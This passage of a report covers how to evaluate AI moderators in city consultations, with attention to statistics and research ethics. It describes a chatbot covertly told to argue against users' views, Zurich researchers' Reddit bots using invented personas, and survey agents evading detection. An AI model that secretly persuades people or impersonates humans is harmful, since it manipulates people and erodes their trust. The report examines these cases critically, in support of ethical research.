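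Lee developed the method for Job Corps, an American training program for disadvantaged young people. Researchers could observe wages only for people with jobs. Four years after the lottery, about 61 percent of those offered the program had a recorded wage, compared with 57 percent of the controls. Trimming 6.8 percent of the group offered the program gave bounds of roughly −2 and 9 percent for the effect on wages. At week 90, the bounds were 4.2 and 4.3 percent, even though wages were missing for about 54 percent of people. The width of the bounds depends on the difference in missing data between the arms, so researchers can lose half the participants in a trial and still estimate the effect precisely for those who remain.

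That reassurance disappears if the assumption about direction is wrong. If the moderator kept 24 quiet residents in the trial and drove out 24 angry ones, the response rates would match and the method would trim nobody, but the comparison could still be biased. As a partial check, researchers can compare the baseline characteristics of respondents in each arm. Velez and colleagues did this and found no sign that respondents differed across 20 characteristics. Their response rates were also nearly equal, at 81.2, 81.2 and 81.3 percent in the three arms, so attrition is an unlikely explanation for their results.

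### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

Their field experiment is the best evidence so far on what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes rather than in a conversation researchers assigned. It tested political persuasion, so it can't show whether a deliberation aid works.

The 4,423 people who enrolled in summer 2026 first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. It offered web search, voice and file uploads, like a commercial product, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. On August 4, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three arms:

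- **Stealth (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Single conversation (632 people).** These people had the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. Then, during the final survey, another chatbot openly argued against their view. People in the other two arms chatted about autumn instead.

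Every participant could earn $4 a week by having at least ten conversations on any subject. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the stealth arm. The researchers then gave all three arms an economics news story and suggested topics about money, which gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up. Even so, basic income never came up for 40 percent of the stealth arm, and it came up in only about 3.4 percent of that arm's conversations.

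The table gives the effects on a three-question measure of support for basic income, counting movement toward the chatbot's side as positive.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95 percent interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| People in the comparison | 2,566 | 1,406 |

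Assignment to the stealth arm made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear at least one argument for the chatbot's side. This is less than 60 because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its assigned side. Using the complier formula, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who heard an argument because of their assignment. So the fact that some people heard no argument accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, leaving a factor of about five.

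Some of the rest probably comes from the messages. The median number of words about basic income was 54 in a stealth conversation and 212 in the open one. Timing may matter too, because people in the open conversation answered immediately afterwards, while others might have heard the stealth argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the stealth effect was 0.099, but that comparison is exploratory and those people selected themselves by what they chose to discuss. Hearing more arguments doesn't seem to have increased the effect. The third of people whose earlier chats suggested the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

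An earlier test on the same platform suggests that assigning the subject makes a large difference. In July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A random half got a version with a hidden instruction to stress social media's benefits for mental health, and the others got a balanced version. The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the later one on basic income. However, the two tests covered different subjects, and the July instruction let the chatbot make a much fuller case.

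An effect measured when researchers pay people to have a particular conversation can shrink when people choose their own conversations. This applies more to an optional chatbot that residents can open at home before a meeting, to be questioned about their views, than to a moderator. If the chatbot improves its users' reasoning by 0.3 standard deviations but only a fifth of residents open it, the average gain across all residents is 0.06. Detecting that would take 25 times as many people as detecting 0.3. Residents who open it might also use it less than participants did in the experiment, which paid people to keep chatting and excluded those who had already lost interest.

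### The pilot in Washington, D.C.

A city that adopts a tool without paying participants or assigning them to conversations can show how many people use it by choice. One example is Washington's pilot of deliberation.io, described in the D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program of New Platform* (2025). The city invited residents to a public session on AI on July 15, 2025, and promised that it, MIT and Stanford would collect and analyze data and share a report when the pilot ended. It planned to make the tool more widely available, depending on the results.

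More than 100 residents took part, according to *AI Public Listening Session* (2025), the office's own November summary. They included homeowners, renters, parents and other caregivers, students and working professionals. The main conclusion was that residents want a single trustworthy way to reach city services without having to know which agency does what. They also asked for plain language and data privacy.

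The tool may have had little to do with that conclusion. An agenda from the D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer shows that residents spent half an hour in breakout groups answering a question about using AI to reach city services. The deliberation.io presentation came almost half an hour after those groups finished. The summary's findings probably came from the face-to-face groups, because they are reported separately for homeowners, caregivers, renters and students or professionals, which matches the wording of the breakout question.

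The online platform instead asked how much the city government should be involved in supporting AI innovation. Over the next four months, people commented, voted on other comments and answered follow-up questions anonymously, according to StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking*. The platform didn't check where participants lived, but Lula Chen of the MIT Governance Lab told StateScoop that most were residents and employees from all eight of the city's wards, with some from Maryland and Virginia.

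The accounts from the city and the universities describe no random assignment and no comparison group. MIT GOV/LAB calls the July event a pilot and says it is exploring opportunities for field studies. Pei and colleagues report randomized tests, such as one on the order in which people see comments, but these were separate online experiments. In November 2025, the city still listed publishing a summary report among its commitments and had set no end date for the pilot.

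The pilot shows that a city can run the platform for months and that people will use it, but it doesn't show that the AI features help. In its summary, the city also says that the feedback "validates" a $4.5 million investment in its web portals. The feedback may support that investment, but people who come to an evening about AI in government services probably want better government websites whether or not they use the tool.

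### What the city could randomize

The simplest change would be to randomly assign half of the visitors to answer the AI's questions before commenting, and let the rest comment right away. Everyone would have chosen to come and would be discussing a real policy, so the comparison would be fair and realistic. With 100 people, however, the city could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.56 standard deviations. With 400, it could detect effects as small as 0.28. If visitors see one another's comments, the city would also have to keep the two groups separate.

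Random invitations can show what happens when a city offers the tool to people who weren't looking for it. The city could send 5,000 randomly chosen residents a link to the AI version and another 5,000 a link to an ordinary comment form, then survey both groups, including people who never clicked. But if only 4 percent use the tool and it helps them by 0.3 standard deviations, the average effect across everyone invited is 0.012 standard deviations, and the city would need about 109,000 survey answers per arm to detect it. With only 10,000 letters, it would be more useful to measure how AI affects participation. If 4 percent accept an ordinary invitation and 3 percent accept one that describes an AI tool, that many letters would usually be enough to detect the difference.

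A city that has already decided to adopt a tool can still measure its effect by introducing it to every area in stages, in an order chosen by lottery. Washington, for example, could add two of its eight wards each month. Suppose comments score 50 everywhere in the first month, before any ward has the tool. If national news about AI adds 3 points everywhere in the second month and the tool adds 4, wards with the tool would score 57 and the others 53, and the 4-point difference would be the tool's effect.

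| | First month | Second month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards that get the tool in the second month | 50 | 57 | +7 |
| Wards still waiting | 50 | 53 | +3 |

The difference-in-differences, 7 − 3, gives the correct effect of 4 points. The city should compare each ward that adopts the tool with wards that don't have it yet. If it used earlier adopters that were still improving with practice, it would underestimate the effect on newer adopters. Once the last two wards adopt the tool, there will be no wards without it to compare them with.

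With only eight wards, the estimate would be imprecise, and a scandal in one ward could distort it. The city would also need to give each ward its own link and check addresses, because a public link would let people in the waiting wards use the tool early. If the city holds many separate meetings, it would do better to randomize the meetings instead.

### Answers that no resident wrote

Checking addresses would also help against a newer threat, AI agents that answer surveys. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that gave coherent survey answers and passed his tests for attention and for AI use. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, then measured how common such answers might be. They chose five tests that commercial AI agents often failed and people rarely did. One measured typing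 patterns, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read.

Among 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4 percent failed at least one test. The rate was 6 percent on Prolific, which many of the trials in this report used, and 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, escaped detection every time, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid $1.

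A study funded by Prolific found even less contamination. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and hasn't let outsiders test its detector. But Zhang and colleagues' own tests also found a low rate on Prolific, so agents probably haven't ruined the existing trials that recruited there.

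People who use AI for part of an answer are harder to catch. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 percent of participants in one pilot on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though some may have had innocent reasons. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that suspected AI answers were longer and more detailed than others, which is a particular problem for measures of reasoning. For example, residents' own comments might score 50 and AI-written ones 80. If AI writes 10 percent of the comments in the AI arm, where using the tool has made people think of asking a chatbot, and 4 percent in the unaided arm, the averages will be 53 and 51.2. The city would measure a gain of 1.8 points even though residents' own comments were no better.

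*A Penny for Your Prompts* recommends asking people directly about AI use, recording keystrokes and adding open-ended attention checks. It found that asking people not to use AI made less difference. The city has the simpler option of giving each resident a single-use survey code, because residents receive a letter at a real address and appear on a live call. The code stops strangers from answering, but residents could still ask a chatbot to write for them.

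If the city removes suspicious answers, it will add to attrition. A test that wrongly flags 2.4 percent of people would remove about 14 of 600 real residents, and it might flag more in one arm than the other. The city should set the removal rule before the trial, apply it without knowing who was in which arm, and report the results with and without the flagged answers. If removal rates differ between the arms, it can use Lee's bounds here too.

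### When the tested model is no longer on sale

A trial can keep its participants and still produce an outdated result. The gun trial's assistant ran on GPT-3 in October 2022, and no city would choose that model today. Velez and colleagues were unusually quick, finishing their last survey on October 1, 2026 and releasing the paper on November 25. A city that spends six months recruiting, two weeks waiting for the follow-up task and several more months coding transcripts could easily find its vendor has switched models.

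Model updates matter more if a tool's effect comes from the model rather than from what the tool asks people to do. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues had two models argue about basic income with people on Prolific. Compared with a chat on another subject, Claude Sonnet moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek by 0.56. That gap is large, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the true gap could be much smaller. DeliberationBench, by contrast, found similar effects across its six models. A trial could test how much its result depends on the model by randomly assigning people in the AI arm to one of two or three models. A benefit that appears with all of them is more likely to survive the next update.

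The city could also keep testing after it buys the tool. If it holds 500 group discussions a year and randomly leaves 50 of them unaided, it could detect a difference as small as about 0.42 standard deviations between group averages each year, compared with 0.56 in the original trial. The drawback is that one group in ten would go without a tool the city believes in. Alternatively, if the tool runs on an openly available model, the city can keep using the exact version it tested, but it would miss any improvements in newer ones.

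## What must an ethics review settle before the trial starts?

A trial can measure an AI moderator's effects accurately and still treat residents badly, or change a decision that binds people who never took part. At American universities, an institutional review board (IRB) reviews most plans for research on people before the work begins. It applies the Common Rule, the federal policy on human subjects research. The government adopted the policy in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)*, 2026).

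Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulations require an IRB to have at least five members (HHS, 2020). One must work outside the sciences, one must have no other tie to the institution, and nobody with a conflicting interest may review a study. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires the board to find that researchers have minimized the risks to participants and that the expected benefits and knowledge justify the remaining risks. The board also checks how researchers will choose participants, obtain consent and protect privacy. It can suspend a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm.

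The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate, though many universities review all their studies of people. If the city tested the moderator with its own money and only the vendor's help, an IRB might never see the plan. Residents would face the same risks, so the city should ask for a review anyway.

Europe has no single equivalent of the Common Rule for social science. Universities usually run their own ethics committees, some of which can only advise. Data protection law applies separately.

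### One evening or three weekends

Some low-risk studies are exempt from full IRB review. The exemption that best fits the transport trial covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand. The intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, and researchers must have no reason to think people will find it offensive or embarrassing. An IRB must also check the privacy protections unless the data is hard to link to individuals or would be harmless if it leaked.

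A federal advisory committee, in recommendations that HHS (2017) published, took "brief" to mean no more than a few hours on a single day. Collecting data can take longer. One evening of discussion with a survey two weeks later could therefore qualify, but an assembly that meets over three weekends could not. (Boards don't always end up with such a narrow result: two universities deemed the eight-week covert persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues exempt.)

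The city should seek a full review even if its trial qualifies for the exemption. The exemption depends on the risks to participants, but the most serious risk in a live consultation may be to people outside the trial.

### Asking for consent before the lottery

The Common Rule requires researchers to explain a study's purpose, length, procedures and foreseeable risks, and who can see the records. The American Political Science Association (APSA) adds who is paying for the research, in APSA's *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*, which it adopted in April 2020. A resident deciding whether to join the transport trial would also want to know:

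- that the group's moderator may be an AI;
- what it can read, and whether it can send private messages;
- that it can make mistakes, and how to report them;
- which company receives the transcript, and whether that company may train models on it;
- what the council will see, and whether it will know which groups had the AI.

The city should explain all this before the lottery, so that everyone agrees to either arm and the arms stay comparable.

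Under the Common Rule, people who refuse to take part must not lose any benefit to which they are otherwise entitled. The chance to advise the council is arguably such a benefit, so the city should offer a discussion outside the trial to people who refuse. City employees and tenants in public housing may also find it hard to refuse a request from the city. The university could send the invitation itself and promise not to tell the city who declined.

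One member's refusal affects the whole group, because the AI moderator reads everyone's messages. Suppose 5 percent of residents object, and any objector can switch the moderator off for their group. About 26 percent of groups of six would lose it (1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>), or 13 of the 50 groups in the AI arm. If the moderator adds 5 points where it stays on, the average effect across all 50 groups would fall to about 3.7 points. Letting the majority overrule the objector would be worse, because the city would be sending someone's words to an AI company without permission.

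Asking before the lottery avoids both outcomes. The 30 or so objectors can join the discussion outside the trial, and anyone who changes their mind during the session can move there too. The platform should then stop sending that person's messages to the AI, while the other five can still decide for themselves. The form should also explain that if someone withdraws later, researchers can delete that person's messages but may miss replies that repeat them.

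An IRB can grant a general waiver of consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk. A second waiver, for studies of public benefit or service programs that state or local officials run or approve, has no such condition. Both waivers also require that the research could not practicably go ahead without them. A city seeking either waiver for a consultation would probably have trouble meeting that requirement, because it is already writing to residents to invite them and can easily ask for their consent.

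### Hiding the hypothesis and hiding the AI

APSA distinguishes four kinds of deception: about who the researchers are or whom they work with, about what they are doing, about why they are doing it, and about the state of the world. Leaving out information can also be deceptive.

The neutral invitation to the transport trial doesn't tell residents that the city hopes the AI will make them more respectful. This seems acceptable, because hardly anyone would refuse if they knew. The exemption still requires residents to agree to the secrecy, so the consent form should tell them that researchers will explain some of the aims afterwards.

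For example, the advisory committee would exempt a study in which diners agree to fill in a survey after their meal and know that they will learn some details later. The diners don't know that the researchers are testing whether suggested tips affect satisfaction. The committee would not exempt a simulated dating app in which a member of the research team rejects every student, because the rejection could humiliate the students even though they agree to some deception.

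Hiding the use of AI from participants is harder to justify than hiding the study's hypothesis. APSA advises researchers to seek consent especially where people would plausibly refuse if asked, and the German survey on AI in deliberation found that AI made people less willing to take part. If researchers conceal the AI because residents would object to it, they are withholding what residents need to know to decide whether to participate. The results would also be less useful to the city, which would have to disclose the AI in ordinary use.

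### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI bots to comment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, as Willison describes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The bots posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

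The forum's moderators described the method in a post that AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. One language model inferred a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from earlier posts. Other models used these guesses and the user's latest post to write replies. Some replies used invented personas, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The AI's instructions falsely stated that users had given informed consent, iAfrica reported.

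According to a draft paper, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people said a reply had changed their view. But the bots could invent life stories to suit their arguments, so the result doesn't show how persuasive an honest AI would be.

A spokeswoman told Ho (2025) that a university ethics committee had considered a project of four studies on using AI to reduce polarization, one of them with chatbots in online forums. The committee warned that this study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were "not legally binding", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers did not follow the recommendations (Retraction Watch, *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to stricter review*, 2025).

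The moderators also reported that the committee had authorized arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again. The researchers had mentioned a provision that lets applicants submit a group of studies together before fully defining each one. They told the moderators that the university's board had approved the study, but that approval evidently did not cover everything they did.

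The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators filed a complaint asking for an apology, an internal review, no publication, and a rule requiring researchers to get moderators' permission before such studies. They told the forum in late April and said they would have refused permission. The university formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter review, including coordination with communities. However, it said it couldn't block publication, and it judged the insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish.

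The researchers who secretly tested AI-generated comments on Reddit defended their experiment in a note quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They argued that people on the forum ask to hear opposing views, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They said they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they also believed their work could help communities resist malicious uses of AI.

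The forum's users invite strangers to persuade them, but its rules banned undisclosed AI, so they had agreed to hear from people. The researchers could have recruited volunteers for a forum where some accounts might be AI. These volunteers would have been more suspicious, making the results less realistic. Velez and colleagues accepted that drawback in their study of covert persuasion by warning participants that they might encounter persuasive information.

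Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the experiment had also damaged the forum, because members might no longer trust that they were debating people. That harm affects even members who never received an AI comment. City consultations depend on similar trust, and residents who discovered a hidden AI in one might ignore the next invitation.

### Can 600 people consent for a whole city?

IRBs are poorly placed to judge harms to a whole community. According to *Protecting the Community*, an article about an experiment that mailed flyers to Montana voters, reviews focus on individuals and generally leave out effects on people in the aggregate. Under the Common Rule, boards also should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the study's risks.

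That instruction doesn't quite fit the transport trial. The council might buy the moderator after reading the results, which would be an effect of applying the findings. But the moderator might also change what residents recommend, and if the council follows their advice, the trial itself will have changed the policy. A board could consider this second effect without breaking the instruction. However, the criterion concerns risks to research subjects, and most people who use the city's roads are not subjects.

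APSA's tenth principle asks researchers to consider the broader social impact of studies on political processes. They generally should not compromise the integrity of such a process without the consent of the people directly engaged by the research. Exceptions may be reasonable if the study is very unlikely to affect political outcomes, or if it examines powerful people or institutions. The principles aren't binding, but researchers who depart from them should explain why when they publish. Researchers also can't leave ethical judgment to a review board.

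In the transport trial, the 600 residents are directly engaged and can give consent. Shopkeepers, drivers and bus passengers are indirectly affected, and APSA asks researchers to consider whether such people should consent too, especially if vulnerable groups could suffer. Because the city can't collect a signature from everyone who uses a road, it could announce the trial, ask the council to approve it in a public vote, and consult groups with a lot to lose, such as disabled residents who rely on street parking. Official approval alone isn't enough, particularly when the officials want the plan to pass.

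The principle usually doesn't apply when researchers only study something another organization is doing. If the city had already chosen to use an AI moderator, researchers could study it on that basis, though they would still have to consider its wider effects. If they persuaded the city to use the moderator so they could test it, they would bear much more of the responsibility.

Some researchers want more freedom to intervene in politics. EGAP (2020), a network that specializes in field experiments, replied to APSA's committee that political scientists are also citizens with a stake in political processes, and that ethical principles should respect their agency. This is a good reason to let researchers campaign for bus lanes, since they would argue openly and opponents could answer, but it is a weaker reason to let them experiment on a consultation.

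The best argument for randomizing is that buying the tool without a trial could do more harm. Suppose the moderator adds 6 points of support for the bus lanes. A city that used it in every group would shift the overall result by 6 points and have no unaided groups for comparison. A trial that used it in half the groups would shift the result by 3 points and give the city a chance of noticing. This argument holds only if the city would otherwise have adopted the tool. If it would have consulted residents without AI, the trial creates the risk. In that case, researchers should begin with a decision that is easy to reverse, such as the hours of a temporary street closure.

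### What the council should see

The city also has to decide what to tell the council before it votes. Suppose 48 percent of residents in the unaided groups and 54 percent in the moderated groups support the bus lanes.

| The council sees | Support | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided groups only | 48% | 300 residents took part without being heard |
| All groups together | 51% | Any influence of the AI is hidden |
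| Both arms, labeled | 48% and 54% | Council members can quote whichever number they like |

If the council treats a majority as a mandate, combining the groups changes a narrow no to a narrow yes. Yet the 6-point gap could be due to chance, because with 300 residents per arm and a design effect of 1.5, its 95 percent confidence interval extends about 10 points either side. Even if the gap is real, the AI moderator may have helped residents understand the plan without favoring it. The city therefore can't expect to learn from the numbers whether the AI steered anyone.

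Showing both arms with labels and intervals is the best of the three options because it lets the council see how much its conclusion depends on the AI. The council should agree beforehand that no percentage will decide the matter. Before the vote, readers who don't know the results should compare the moderator's summaries with what residents wrote. If they find that it regularly left out objections to the parking charges, the council should rely mainly on the unaided groups, and the city should invite the other 300 residents to meet again without the AI. Throwing out their answers without doing so would penalize them for the city's choice of software.

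If the problem is discovered only after the vote, the city should disclose it and the council should reconsider. Reconsidering is easier if the council has set a date to review the bus lanes before it builds anything permanent.

### Political opinions in the transcripts

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats political opinions as a special category of data, which organizations may process only under an exception such as explicit consent or, with safeguards, scientific research. Residents' party loyalties clearly count as political opinions, and their views on a disputed council plan may too. Software that guesses people's politics from their messages, as the Zurich researchers' software did, can create such data even if nobody has stated an opinion.

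A signed consent form doesn't automatically satisfy European data protection law. People may not feel free to refuse a public authority, which can make their consent invalid. A European city would therefore need to settle the legal basis for using the data separately from research ethics.

If the AI moderator runs on a company's servers, the company receives every message. The contract should bar the company from training models on the transcripts and state where it will store them and when it will delete them. American consent forms must state whether researchers might reuse the data in other studies after removing people's identities. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the Common Rule protects people well enough when researchers reuse identifiable data to develop AI, and notes concerns that AI is making it easier to identify people in anonymized data.

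Removing names is often not enough to keep participants anonymous. A resident who writes that the plan will take away the loading bay outside her bakery on Elm Street has identified herself. Survey answers can also identify people. Suppose the city publishes each person's district (one of ten), age group (one of six), gender (one of two) and party (one of three), which gives 360 combinations. If 600 residents were spread evenly at random among them, about 19 percent, or 113 people, would be the only participant with their combination. A neighbor who knew that one of them had taken part could look up their answers.

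APSA lists freedom of information requests and subpoenas among the threats to confidentiality. An opponent of the plan might be able to obtain transcripts from the city as public records. The university should hold the transcripts and give the city only results for whole groups, though this may not protect them from a court order. Nobody can promise residents that the other five people in their group will keep the discussion confidential.

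### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places further duties on organizations that supply or use AI. Since February 2025, it has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's choices and are likely to cause significant harm. An ordinary AI moderator would fall well outside this ban.

The disclosure duties matter more for a city. Under the Act's original timetable, they apply from August 2, 2026. If an AI system talks to people, its supplier must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Organizations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This second duty could apply to a group statement that an AI mediator drafts and the city publishes.

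The Act's "high-risk" category includes AI intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them. A moderator for an advisory discussion probably falls outside it, though this would be less clear if the city put the bus lanes to a referendum. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk rules, so a city that might be affected needs to check the current dates.

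The Act exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts most testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. Companies that test high-risk systems outside an official testing program generally need an approved plan and participants' informed consent. The vendor of a commercial AI moderator therefore can't assume it is exempt from the Act just because a university is running the trial.

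### Limits, backup and stopping rules

The easiest way to prevent harm is to give the AI moderator less freedom. It can do its job without recommending an option, claiming personal experience, guessing anyone's politics or stating facts that aren't in the briefing. Before the trial, staff could play angry or distressed residents to test whether it keeps to these limits. The researchers should send any later change in its instructions to the IRB, even one the vendor considers minor.

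Human staff should be able to take over. Velez and colleagues built a system that immediately alerted staff to sensitive or unsafe exchanges. If 100 groups met at once, ten people could each watch the alerts from ten groups. The unaided groups need the same backup, both for their safety and because the trial would otherwise compare groups that have both an AI and human backup with groups that have neither.

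The city should also write down in advance what would stop the trial. One serious incident, such as a threat or a leak of someone's private message, should be enough to switch off the moderator in that group. Stopping the whole trial requires a rule that can distinguish a dangerous tool from bad luck. Suppose serious incidents normally occur in 2 percent of groups, and the rule is to stop if three of the first 25 moderated groups have one. If the moderator is harmless, there is about a 1 percent chance of stopping the trial by mistake. If it raises the rate to 15 percent, there is about a 75 percent chance of stopping the trial. Stopping after two such groups instead would raise that chance to about 91 percent, but would also raise the chance of stopping a harmless trial to about 9 percent.

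The city can't use the same approach for steering because halfway through, with 150 residents per arm, the interval for the difference in support would extend about 14 points either side of the estimate. Staff would learn more by reading a sample of the moderator's messages each evening. Good early results wouldn't give them a comparable reason to stop the trial, because unaided groups aren't in danger and repeatedly checking for a significant benefit makes a false positive more likely.

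### Debriefing and independence

At the end of the trial, researchers should tell every resident, including those who left early, what the trial was testing, which arm they were in and what the moderator did. If the researchers withheld anything important, they should also let residents withdraw their data.

A full explanation of the study would reveal the hypothesis, so it should normally wait until after the two-week follow-up. Corrections can't always wait. If the moderator told a group that a $60 permit would cost $90, residents might repeat the mistake to neighbors or the council. The researchers should correct it as soon as everyone has finished that evening's quiz. This will change what the follow-up measures, but leaving people misinformed before a public decision would be worse.

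The people who make these decisions should not stand to gain from a good result. The vendor wants a sale, the transport department wants its bus lanes, and the officials who chose the tool want their choice to prove right. Researchers can have a stake too, especially if they built the tool, as the teams behind deliberation.io and the Stanford platform did. Someone outside all these groups should have the power to stop the trial, and analysts with no stake in the tool should run the main comparison.

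The American Political Science Association (APSA) asks researchers to disclose their funding, their role and any special access that a partner gave them. The university's contract with the vendor and the city should let it publish the results whatever they are. The vendor could have a few weeks to point out factual errors or confidential information, but neither the vendor nor the city should be able to veto publication or change the primary outcome.
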